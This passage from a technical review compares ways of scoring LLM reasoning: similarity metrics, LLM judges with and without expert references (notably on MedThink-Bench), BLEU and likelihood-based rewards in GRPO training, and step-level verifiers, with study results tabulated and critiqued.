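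A score that grades chains imperfectly can still be useful for choosing among them. Prasad and colleagues had the language model FLAN T5-XXL write 20 chains for each GSM8K problem and kept the one that ranked best. Accuracy was 20.5% with ReCEval and at most 19.0% with ROSCOE, compared with 17.3% when the model wrote a single chain by always choosing the most probable word. The comparison doesn't include picking one of the 20 chains at random or taking their most common answer, so it is unclear how much of this modest improvement comes from recognising better reasoning.

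### Longer chains from newer models

Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, tested both suites on chains that five reasoning models wrote about 8,600 factual claims. The models had 3 to 20 billion parameters and included small DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers degraded the chains by different amounts and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. Across the five models, Somers' D, a measure of rank agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.13 for ROSCOE's alignment and similarity groups, and between 0.00 and 0.05 for ReCEval.

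The MarODE paper also compared the scores with human judgments on four reasoning datasets. MarODE, the score it introduces, combines the order of the steps, redundancy and direction, and support from evidence.

| Score | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCOE, combined | −0.01 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| ReCEval | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
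| MarODE | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Nandi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they used different chains and judgments from the earlier studies, so their low figures don't disprove the earlier ones. Their LLM judge also did no better than chance on three of the four datasets, which suggests that the judge was weak or the test unusually hard. MarODE reached 0.34 at best. Still, ROSCOE and ReCEval had scored much better in their developers' own tests, and neither did consistently well here.

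Length may be part of the problem for ReCEval, because it scores a chain by its worst step. Suppose the inference model wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, independently of each other. The chance that it rejects at least one step in a sound chain is then 23% for five steps and 87% for 40. A verifier trained on labelled steps may make fewer such mistakes, but its chance of wrongly failing a sound chain also grows with length if one rejected step is enough to fail the chain.

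## Expert medical rationales: MedThink-Bench

Nandi and colleagues' LLM judge did badly, but a judge given a list of reasoning steps to look for did far better in a medical study. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) built MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions with reasoning steps that medical experts wrote and agreed on. They used it to compare three kinds of automatic scoring with experts' grades.

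The questions come from ten existing datasets and cover ten domains, including diagnosis, treatment, pharmacology and ethics. Two physicians independently annotated each question, and a third settled any disagreement. Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their answers. They included OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and three medical models, MedGemma-27B, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and Med42-70B. Experts graded each rationale by the share of necessary steps that it contained:

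$$R = \frac{\text{necessary steps present in the rationale}}{\text{all necessary steps}}$$

BLEU, ROUGE-L, METEOR, BLEURT and BERTScore compared each model's whole rationale with the experts' whole rationale. GPT-4o-mini also judged the rationales, both with and without an expert reference. Without the reference, it received only the question, the answer and the model's rationale. It estimated how many steps the question needed, then how many of them the rationale supported. With the reference, it received the expert steps one at a time and judged whether the rationale supported each, and the score was the share of steps it judged to be supported.

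| Scoring | Correlation with experts (Pearson) | Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall) | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity metrics | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 | 0.554 and 0.630 (BERTScore) |
| Judge without a reference | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.823 and 0.907 |
| Judge with a reference | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.482 and 0.769 |
| Experts | – | – | 0.453 and 0.759 |

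The twelve models form 66 pairs. Leaving ties aside, the judge with a reference ordered 62 of them as the experts did, compared with 35 for the judge without a reference and 20 for the worst similarity metric. BERTScore ranked Med42-70B first, while the experts ranked it last. BLEURT and the experts both ranked MedGemma-27B first, but BLEURT's overall ranking was no closer to the experts' than chance. With so few models, even the worst metric's correlation of −0.39 could be due to chance, so the metrics may be unrelated to the experts' ranking rather than the reverse of it. A lack of relation would still be a poor result, because each model's score is an average across 500 rationales.

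### Two thirds of the marks for a wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a 62-year-old patient who has spent a week in hospital after a stroke. He develops a fever and a purulent cough, and an X-ray shows a new consolidation in one lung. The question asks which of five microorganisms is the most likely cause. The experts' rationale has three steps:

1. The blood count and the fever suggest a bacterial infection.
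2. New symptoms of this kind a week after admission suggest hospital-acquired pneumonia.
3. In early-onset cases without a ventilator, *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause.

Llama-3.3-70B recognised the bacterial infection and the hospital-acquired pneumonia. It then chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae* because that bacterium can also cause the disease. The answer was wrong, but the rationale scored 2/3. The researchers present this as an advantage over answer accuracy, which would have given the model no credit for its two reasonable steps.

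The example also shows some weaknesses of the score. It counts every step equally, even though the missing step decides the answer. The score is a form of recall, so false statements don't lower it as long as the expected steps are present. For example, Llama's rationale calls a count of 8,900 white blood cells "slightly elevated", but that is within the normal adult range. The expert steps are also questionable. Clinicians usually call hospital-acquired pneumonia early-onset only in the first four days or so after admission, and this patient had been in the hospital for a week.

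Equal weighting may help explain why MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score from the experts, 0.759, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. If every question had three steps, and a rationale contained all three when the answer was right and two when it was wrong, the average score even at 38.4% accuracy would be 0.384 + 0.616 × 2/3, or about 0.79. o3 had the highest answer accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score than MedGemma-27B. OpenAI does not reveal o3's full reasoning, so its visible rationales may have left out steps that were in the full reasoning.

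### Was the reference or the comparison at fault?

The similarity metrics and the successful judge used the same expert rationales. This suggests that the references were useful and the similarity comparison was the weak part. The pneumonia case fits this explanation. The model's rationale is about twice as long as the experts' and repeats much of the patient's history. Extra text lowers precision in BLEU and BERTScore, whether or not the rationale contains the steps the experts wanted.

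The judge also looked for one step at a time, while the metrics compared whole texts. Golovneva and colleagues had already shown that comparing embeddings step by step can work well when there is a reference, at least on grade-school maths. Zhou and colleagues did not test such a score, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from using a language model and how much from splitting the reference into steps.

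The comparison between the two judges has a similar problem. The judge without a reference had to write its own list of necessary steps with the rationale in front of it. It probably listed the steps it had just read and then found nearly all of them, which would explain why it gave every model an average above 0.82. A judge without a reference might have done better if it had simply rated each rationale from 1 to 5.

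However, a list of points to check does not always improve a judge. In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), LLM judges assessed plain-language summaries of clinical trials. One judge first extracted key elements from the trial's abstract, such as the patients and the treatments. Its average Kendall correlation with the ratings of two senior medical students was 0.474, compared with 0.475 for GPT-4 without the extraction. The expert steps in MedThink-Bench may have helped more because they contain medical knowledge that the question leaves out.

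### Experts who graded their own steps

The high correlations may also reflect how the experts graded. One part of the paper describes them deciding for themselves which steps were necessary. Another describes them checking whether each annotated step was present, which is almost exactly what the winning judge did. The preprint's list of contributions credits the same ten people with writing the annotations and grading the models, so even if they graded without the written steps in front of them, they may well have had the same steps in mind.

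The correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 are good evidence that GPT-4o-mini can find an expert's steps in a longer text, but weaker evidence that covering those steps is the same as reasoning well. An independent panel that rated the reasoning's validity without seeing the steps would have been a better test.

This method could take marks off a rationale that follows another valid route, because the list of steps comes from one solution. Suppose a model diagnosed hospital-acquired pneumonia from the X-ray and the timing, and correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus* as the most common cause, but didn't discuss the blood count. It would cover two of the three steps and score 2/3, the same as Llama's wrong answer. No one has reported how often this happens on MedThink-Bench. The problem is smaller than with BLEU, since a judge can accept any wording of a step.

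*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) offers a partial remedy. It gives full marks for completeness to a response that covers the required components "or clinically defensible equivalents", and the lowest mark to one that omits several critical components, such as a dangerous diagnosis or a contraindication, so steps no longer count equally. But someone has to decide which equivalents are defensible, which brings back some of the expert labour that automatic scoring was supposed to save.

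Some independent evidence suggests that coverage matters to physicians. *MedGuideX* (2026) introduced a medical model whose rationales covered 62.8% of clinicians' reference steps, compared with 50.8% for GPT-5.0. Two physicians compared the models' rationales for 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly. They preferred MedGuideX on completeness 36 times and GPT-5.0 three times, and favoured MedGuideX in 79.3% of the decided comparisons on validity. On conciseness they split 17 to 16. Coverage thus agreed with the physicians' judgments of completeness but was little guide to conciseness. The sample is small, and the paper notes that selection favoured MedGuideX's rationales.

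### The judge's errors

Zhou and colleagues also compared the judge's decisions with the experts'. Its precision averaged 0.849 and its recall 0.839, so the experts disagreed with about 15% of the credit it gave, and it missed about 16% of what they credited. In one case, it credited a line of reasoning that Qwen3-32B had tried and later rejected. This mistake could become more common with models that write long, exploratory chains, which may include the right idea even if they later reject it.

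Scores also depend on the judge model. Ten models judged the same rationales, written by Llama-3.3-70B. Seven gave average scores between 0.522 and 0.553, but three small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave between 0.704 and 0.891. The smaller models apparently answered "yes" far too often, much as other LLM judges accept empty opening phrases. Rewording the prompt had much less effect, moving GPT-4o-mini's average only between 0.538 and 0.567. The larger judges may still have disagreed about individual rationales, even though their averages were similar.

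Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, also found that a reference helps only if the judge is capable enough. They had small Qwen3 models pick the better of two responses, with or without a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the models' accuracy on reasoning problems, where guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | No reference (%) | With a reference (%) | No reference, but reasons before deciding (%) |
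|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.5 | 50.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8 | 74.4 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.1 | 85.7 | 96.1 |

The reference added more than eight points for the two larger models and nothing for the smallest. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped all three more than the reference did. For the 4B model, though, reasoning took about 2.5 times the original computation, compared with about 1.5 times for the reference. A stronger judge may therefore need the reference less. GPT-4o-mini was already a small, inexpensive model in 2025, so its failure without a reference on MedThink-Bench is weak evidence about the best judges available now.

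### What each kind of scoring costs

The researchers timed how long it took to score one model's rationales for all 500 questions. The table includes only the judges that were given a reference, and the times per rationale are calculated from the totals.

| Scoring | Total (minutes) | Per rationale | API fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All similarity metrics together | 9.0 | 1 second | None |
| Judge, GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 6 seconds | $0.80 |
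| Judge, MedGemma-27B | 74.8 | 9 seconds | None |
| Judge, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 310.7 | 37 seconds | None |
| Experts | 3,708.3 | 7.4 minutes | – |

The experts needed nearly 62 hours per model, or about 740 hours for all twelve. Even the slowest LLM judge was about twelve times faster. The similarity metrics were faster still, but saving 43 minutes and 80 cents is a poor reason to prefer scores that don't track the experts' grades. *Artificial Authority*, a 2026 review of LLM judges in healthcare, cites a similar gap in grading summaries of patient records, where a judge took 22 seconds per summary and physicians took about ten minutes.

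These figures leave out the hardware for the two judges that ran locally and the work of writing the references. If annotating a question took each of two physicians as long as grading one rationale, the references would have taken about 124 hours, and they probably took much longer. The similarity metrics and the judge both need those references. Only a judge without a reference avoids this work, so it matters whether such judges always perform as badly as they did here.

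### Medical tests since MedThink-Bench

*Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found only weak to moderate correlations between text-similarity metrics and physicians' ratings of accuracy. Three specialist physicians rated answers to 25 questions about rare lymphatic diseases. They liked GPT-4's answers best, so those became the references for scoring the 150 answers from six other models. Spearman correlations with the physicians' ratings were 0.240 for METEOR, 0.325 for ROUGE-L, 0.361 for BLEU and 0.406 for BERTScore.

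| Judge | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.758 | 0.690 |
| GPT-4o | 0.727 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 0.596 | 0.409 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.552 | 0.388 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.506 | 0.183 |

These results support the main result of MedThink-Bench, since every judge with a reference beat every similarity metric. But the two strongest judges did almost as well without the reference, and Qwen3-32B did no worse. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o without a reference, the paper's text gives slightly lower figures (0.661 and 0.662) than its table, but the difference doesn't affect these conclusions. The study concerns the accuracy of answers, which may be easier to judge than the completeness of reasoning. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers, which may have favoured the GPT-4 judge when it used them.

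The similarity metrics did better here than on MedThink-Bench. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the metrics ranked the models differently from the physicians, but the published averages show more agreement than that suggests. Phi-4, which the physicians ranked highest of the six models, also came first on ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore. ROUGE-L put 11 of the 15 pairs of models in the physicians' order, with one tie. Six models are too few to establish much, but the metrics were of some use for ranking them.

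An average correlation can also hide erratic scores. GPT-4o scored one answer about hereditary risk 50 times and gave it a 5 in 52% of the runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%. The physicians had given it a 5. GPT-4 had written this answer, so the judge was apparently comparing it with an identical reference. This instability was rare in the study.

*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) checked the steps a model wrote for errors, which a coverage score ignores. Two experts found errors in 44 of 202 steps. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 between the two experts and between 0.70 and 0.84 for the experts and an LLM judge. So LLM judges can agree with experts almost as well as experts agree with each other, on individual steps as well as on coverage.

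The least favourable medical evidence on LLM judges comes from *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open-weight judges on German hospital documents, mostly summaries. Replacing the expert panel with LLM judges changed 57.2% of the ratings on individual criteria and 41.7% of the winners in paired comparisons. In a separate task, the judges found between 13% and 90% of clinical errors, depending on the judge and prompt. When the order of the summaries changed, all six judges were more likely to switch their vote to a machine-written summary than to a human-written one. The judges assessed documents without a list of expert reasoning steps, so these results don't contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, but they show that a high correlation in one medical task doesn't guarantee one in another.

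### References outside medicine

Studies of other kinds of text mostly find that references help judges. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), 11 open-source judges reached an average accuracy of 79.1% with references written by GPT-4o, and weaker judges gained more than stronger ones. Pairs of judges agreed with each other 81.4% of the time, up from 76.6% without references. *RAVEL* (2026) tested judges on writing tasks by removing parts of their instructions, and removing the reference worsened their judgments most. On complete pieces of writing, their agreement with people about which of two texts was better fell to 56%, not far above chance.

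A reference can also mislead a judge when many different outputs are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Accuracy was averaged over sentences with and without errors, so that guessing would score 0.5. A judge that saw only the summary scored 0.565, and one that also saw a correct reference summary scored 0.552. Showing the judge the original article made it much more precise, but adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of that gain. References did help on questions with a single correct answer.

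A judge that treats one good summary as the standard may count legitimate differences as errors, the same fault that made similarity metrics unreliable on explanations of images. Medical rationales fall somewhere between the two cases Kumar and colleagues describe, because a multiple-choice question has one correct answer but often several ways to reach it. Checking whether a rationale supports each expert step probably reduces this risk, since the judge isn't asked to penalise anything extra. The judge can still mark down a sound argument for leaving out an unnecessary step.

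## BLEU as a training reward: where word overlap works

Reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer a model tries, so a fast metric is attractive. For open-ended requests, the score usually comes from a reward model, a language model trained on people's choices between answers to predict which they would prefer. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether BLEU could replace the reward model for general instructions, such as requests for information, advice or a piece of writing. The results are among the best reported for word overlap, though they concern whole answers and not chains of reasoning.

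### Agreement with users' choices

On the website Chatbot Arena, users enter a prompt, compare two models' answers and choose the better one. Chang and colleagues took 889 prompts for which the user had chosen a winner, and had several language models write reference answers. They then checked how often the user had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

| Method | Agreement with users (%) |
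|---|---|
| Choosing the longer answer | 65.1 |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9 |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5 |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72 |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2 |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7 |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6 |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but its results section gives 77.6%. The second figure is more likely to be right, because it appears beside the other detailed results and puts the larger model slightly above the smaller one. If 77.6% is correct, BLEU with five references closes about three quarters of the gap between the length rule and the best reward model. ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU. Combining BLEU with a reward model worked better than either alone, so the two probably measure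 partly different qualities.

Several references help because BLEU gives credit for a word sequence that appears in any of them. This reduces the problem that made metrics unreliable on explanations of images, where the single reference was only one of many good answers. Reference quality also matters. With a reference from the tiny Qwen model, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer answer.

Gemini is a much stronger model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, whereas Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched word sequences in a long reference obscure the useful signal. BLEU's brevity penalty is another possible explanation. If a reference is 4.5 times as long as an answer, making the answer 10% longer raises the penalty factor by about 50%, compared with 16% for a reference 1.6 times as long. A very long reference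 therefore makes BLEU behave more like the length rule.

### How training with BLEU works

The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same prompt.
2. BLEU scores each answer against the reference.
3. GRPO converts each score r into an advantage, which shows how far the answer is above or below the group's average.
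4. An update makes the words of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable.

The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a group has four answers with BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. All four scores are low, as they usually are for open-ended answers, but this does no harm because the advantages depend only on the differences between scores within the group.

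Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly related to writing, and trained on the 5,000 for which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote 45.2% of the references in the larger collection, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The table shows the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The Llama model had some supervised training before these experiments.

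| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU improved all three models and, for Qwen2.5-7B, came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model. Random rewards had almost no effect on that model, so the improvement must come from BLEU and not from the training procedure alone. BLEU was also faster to compute, with the faster of two implementations taking 0.0008 seconds per answer, about a fiftieth of the 8B reward model's time.

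GRPO with BLEU compares less favourably with supervised training when both get the same number of training steps. Supervised training, which teaches the model to predict the reference word by word, then beat BLEU on both Qwen models and almost tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods use data and computation too differently for any comparison to be strictly fair. Still, much of the benefit may come from the references, with BLEU as one of several ways to learn from them.

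The choice of prompts and references had a large effect. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, which is below the untrained model. The 45.3 came from using the references already in the dataset. References written by o4-mini, Claude, Llama or DeepSeek gave between 41.2 and 42.9, and five references together gave 44.2. Adding references therefore didn't help as consistently in training as it had in predicting users' choices.

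Training with Gemini's references gave only 34.6, hardly better than no training. The references averaged 670 tokens, but training limited answers to 512, so the model often could not match their length, however good its answer was.

### Facts, format and human ratings

Summarisers that Paulus and colleagues trained only on ROUGE produced broken sentences. To check whether training with BLEU had a similar effect, two people compared answers to 120 benchmark prompts from two Qwen2.5-7B models, one trained with BLEU and the other with the reward model. They did not know which model had written which answer. One person rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%.

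These results show no collapse in quality, but they are weaker evidence of equality than they seem. "At least as good" includes ties, so two equally good models should each score above 50% if there are any ties. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer outright in 47.5% of cases. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, though neither had helped set up the comparison, and their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 on the 63 cases where neither chose a tie).

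Chang and colleagues attribute the success to stronger base models, better training algorithms and good references. They argue that a strong reference contains the right facts in the right format, so an answer that shares its word sequences tends to have both. One task was to give the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English. The answer that labelled both languages and gave the correct 6.1 billion scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. Another task was to judge whether some financial advice was fraudulent and reply in a structured data format. Both answers identified the advice as fraudulent and cited the same unrealistic promise of a 200% return, but the one in the required format scored 8.7 out of 100 and the other 2.7. BLEU helped there because the answers had much the same reasoning but different formats.

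The researchers also measured factual accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and checks them against web searches. The BLEU-trained model scored 89.0 on one set of questions and 54.2 on another, compared with 87.0 and 50.5 for the model trained with the reward model. On a third set, the BLEU-trained model scored 60.5 and the other model 60.7.

However, VeriScore does not check whether an answer addresses the question. When asked how old the world's oldest living person was, the BLEU-trained model gave a wrong birth date and no age. It added that she had lived through both world wars and seen many technological advances. At least 13 of the answer's 19 claims counted as supported, including two nearly identical claims about the First World War.

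### Where BLEU does poorly

Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with users' choices on 18,219 examples, sorted by subject. BLEU came closest to the reward models in writing and code but did poorly in mathematics and reasoning. The researchers suggest this is because equivalent mathematical expressions can be written very differently, and because the software that splits text into words may handle equations badly.

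Word overlap is also better at predicting which of two whole answers users will choose than whether a single reasoning step is valid. Two models' answers to an open-ended request usually differ in many ways, such as facts, format, completeness and length. Each difference changes how many word sequences match the reference, so a rough count of matches can often identify the better answer. The correctness of a mathematical solution, however, may depend on one number, which hardly affects BLEU.

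GRPO would make this worse because it gives every word in an answer the same advantage. If a flawed solution resembles the reference more than the other seven do, the update reinforces its wrong step along with its correct ones. Users may not notice such errors, so even a metric that agreed perfectly with their choices would partly measure plausibility.

Chang and colleagues also tried having the model write out its reasoning before answering. The benchmark average fell from 45.3 to 38.6, mostly because of large losses on the harder benchmarks. BLEU scored only the final answers, so this result does not show that BLEU is a bad reward for reasoning. The prompts were also general instructions, and the researchers cite earlier evidence that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

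### Choosing a solution by regenerating the question

Similarity can help with mathematics if the reference is the question instead of a solution. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *CCQA*, used this idea to choose among several solutions by the same small language model. The model first solves each problem five times. If at least three solutions give the same answer, that answer wins. Otherwise, a second model reads each solution and tries to reconstruct the question. The method compares each reconstruction with the original question and chooses the solution with the highest score:

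$$\text{score} = 0.4 \cdot \text{BLEU} + 0.6 \cdot \text{cosine similarity of sentence embeddings}$$

For example, one solution subtracts 11 pounds of strawberries from a total of 30 to find how much Marco picked. The second model reconstructed a question from this solution about Marco and his dad that contained both weights. A solution that used the wrong total would have led to a different question.

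This use of similarity avoids the problem of multiple valid solutions, because every correct solution should lead back to the same question. But it probably can't detect every kind of error. In the apple problem, a solution that starts with 15 apples instead of 12 would produce a visibly different question, but one that starts with 12, subtracts 5 and wrongly gets 8 would still produce the right question.

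Kim and Yoon tested eight models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on six benchmarks. The method was more accurate than ordinary majority voting in 36 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, equally accurate in seven and less accurate in five. On GSM8K, the average gain was 1.4 percentage points and the largest gains were about 3.5 points, but the strongest model improved only from 69.31% to 69.60%.

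The method only affects problems without a majority answer, so the results on those problems are the most informative. Accuracy on them rose from 19.15% to 22.11% on GSM8K and from 26.48% to 28.68% on CommonsenseQA. It rose much more on StrategyQA, from 36.88% to 48.03%, but part of that gain may come from choosing a solution that answers the question at all. StrategyQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, and five such answers always produce a majority, so the reconstruction step can only apply when some solutions give neither answer.

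### Rewards for resembling reference reasoning

*BLEUBERI* compared answers with reference answers. Other researchers have rewarded models for resembling a reference's reasoning, usually because a reward for correct final answers gives no guidance on a problem that the model never solves. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by comparing one step at a time. They split expert solutions into steps, gave the model the problem and the earlier expert steps, and had it think freely before writing the next step. The reward is a string similarity between that step and the expert's:

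$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

M is the number of elements in matching blocks of the two texts, and T is the total number of elements in both. The free thinking before the step does not count toward the reward, so the model can reason in its own way.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. On competition mathematics, their method clearly beat supervised training, which made the model worse, and reinforcement learning on correct answers alone, which helped only slightly. Using the similarity reward first and then the correctness reward worked best.

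This is good evidence that string similarity can help a model learn reasoning. When the earlier steps are fixed, the next step probably has fewer reasonable versions than a whole solution, so the reference is a fairer standard. But the score is no better at recognising validity. If it compares characters, "12 - 5 = 8" still scores 0.9 against an expert's "12 - 5 = 7". The later training on correct answers can presumably fix some of what the similarity reward misses.

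*LambdaPO* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds the ROUGE-L score against a reference solution to a reward for the correct answer, in order to distinguish an attempt that failed at the last step from one that was wrong throughout. In the apple example, the copy with the wrong number has a ROUGE-L of 0.92, and the correct paraphrase has 0.18. If a correct answer earns 1 and the two rewards are added without weighting, the paraphrase scores 1.18 and the copy 0.92. The correctness reward thus prevents the most damaging mistake, which is scoring a wrong solution above a correct one, but among correct solutions the model still earns more for wording close to the reference. LambdaPO outperformed standard GRPO on mathematics and question answering, but it also changes how training compares the answers in a group, so the improvement can't be attributed to ROUGE-L alone.

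Word overlap was less successful in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, a 2026 study that rewarded a medical model for using the same set of words as a reference's reasoning, with a penalty for repetition. The reward gave the model some useful guidance, but less than a reward based on paths through a knowledge graph, which is a network of linked facts. The paper notes that the overlap reward encourages a model to mention the right medical entities but doesn't check the logic that connects them. Because it compares sets of words, "the infection caused the fever" and "the fever caused the infection" would earn the same reward.

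A language model can also do the matching. *DRT* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, rewards the share of reference steps that a judge model finds in the generated reasoning, a measure similar to the one used on MedThink-Bench. It adds a reward for the correct answer and a bonus that allows some exploration beyond the reference. Simple overlap is still used for tasks without a checkable answer. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) trains models to write poetry and summarise meetings, using a weighted average of word-level F1 and ROUGE-L as the reward.

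### Rewards based on the likelihood of the answer

Another family of rewards uses a reference answer without comparing any texts. The model writes its reasoning z for a prompt p, and the reward is the log-probability that it then assigns to the reference answer a*:

$$R = \log \pi(a^* \mid p, z)$$

Reasoning that makes the right answer more likely gets a higher reward, whatever its wording or method. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses this reward because it gives more information than a right-or-wrong score. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead measures how likely the reference answer is after the model has given its own answer, which gives partial credit to answers close to the reference.

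In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared several versions on two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model always chose the most probable next word in its answer.

| Reward | Llama 3B, MATH | Qwen 3B, MATH | Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
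| Correct or incorrect | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability of the reference answer | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Log-probability of the reference answer | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |

The likelihood rewards matched or slightly beat the correctness reward in most cases, without needing a program to check answers. Log-probability did worse when the model sampled its answers at random. Under that sampling, Llama answered 34.7% of MATH problems correctly when trained with log-probability, compared with 41.4% when trained with the correctness reward.

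The researchers then turned to long mathematical proofs, where no program could check the answer. The models learned nothing from the plain probability reward because the probability of reproducing a long proof exactly is practically zero. If a model gives each of 300 words a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. Raising each word's probability to 0.6 brings the total to only about 10⁻⁶⁷, but it increases the log-probability by about 55, so a reward based on log-probability can reflect the improvement.

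With the log-probability reward, the models learned to predict the reference proofs better, but they almost stopped writing reasoning beforehand. Llama's reasoning shrank from an average of 474 tokens to about 9, including formatting marks. Llama's predictions were then as good as those from ordinary supervised training, which uses no written reasoning. Forcing the model to keep its reasoning made the results worse.

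Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, the model tended to assign the reference a higher probability when its reasoning was shorter, which may have started the decline. They also suggest that writing a long proof may give the model enough room to reason internally. An earlier method with a similar reward eventually beat supervised training on long answers, but it trained for about ten times as long.

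## Checking the steps themselves

A solution can resemble a reference, or reach the right answer, and still contain a bad step. Step verification looks for that step directly. A checker splits the solution into steps, judges whether each one follows from the problem and the steps before it, and combines the verdicts. ROSCOE and ReCEval also scored individual steps, but relied mainly on embeddings and general inference models. Most newer checkers are language models, either process reward models or critic models. A process reward model is trained on steps labelled right or wrong and scores each new step. A critic model is a general language model prompted to find the error.

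Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, write the verdict on step t as a probability:

$$q_t = P(v_t = 1 \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_t)$$

Here x is the problem, r₁ to rₜ are the steps so far, and vₜ is 1 if step t follows from what comes before it. The formula needs no reference solution. It concerns only the written argument, so a high probability doesn't show that the model relied on the step to reach its answer.

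### One bad step in four

Suppose a shop buys five crates of 12 apples, sells 24, throws away 6 bad ones and shares the rest among five baskets. Each basket should get 6 apples. A model subtracts 24 from 60, gets 46 instead of 36, and carries the mistake through to the end. The table compares each step with the correct version and includes invented examples of the probabilities a verifier might assign.

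| Step | Words shared with the correct step | Verifier's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five crates of 12 hold 60 apples. | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| After the shop sells 24, 46 apples are left. | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| After 6 go bad, 40 apples are left. | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Shared among 5 baskets, that is 8 apples each. | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The average overlap is 0.91, so this chain would probably pass a similarity check. The verifier catches the mistake, but the average of its four probabilities is 0.73, which might pass too. The result therefore also depends on how the probabilities are combined. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes using either the average or the minimum, which is 0.05 here. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.04. Another option is to report the first step that falls below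 a threshold such as 0.5, which also shows the reader where to look.

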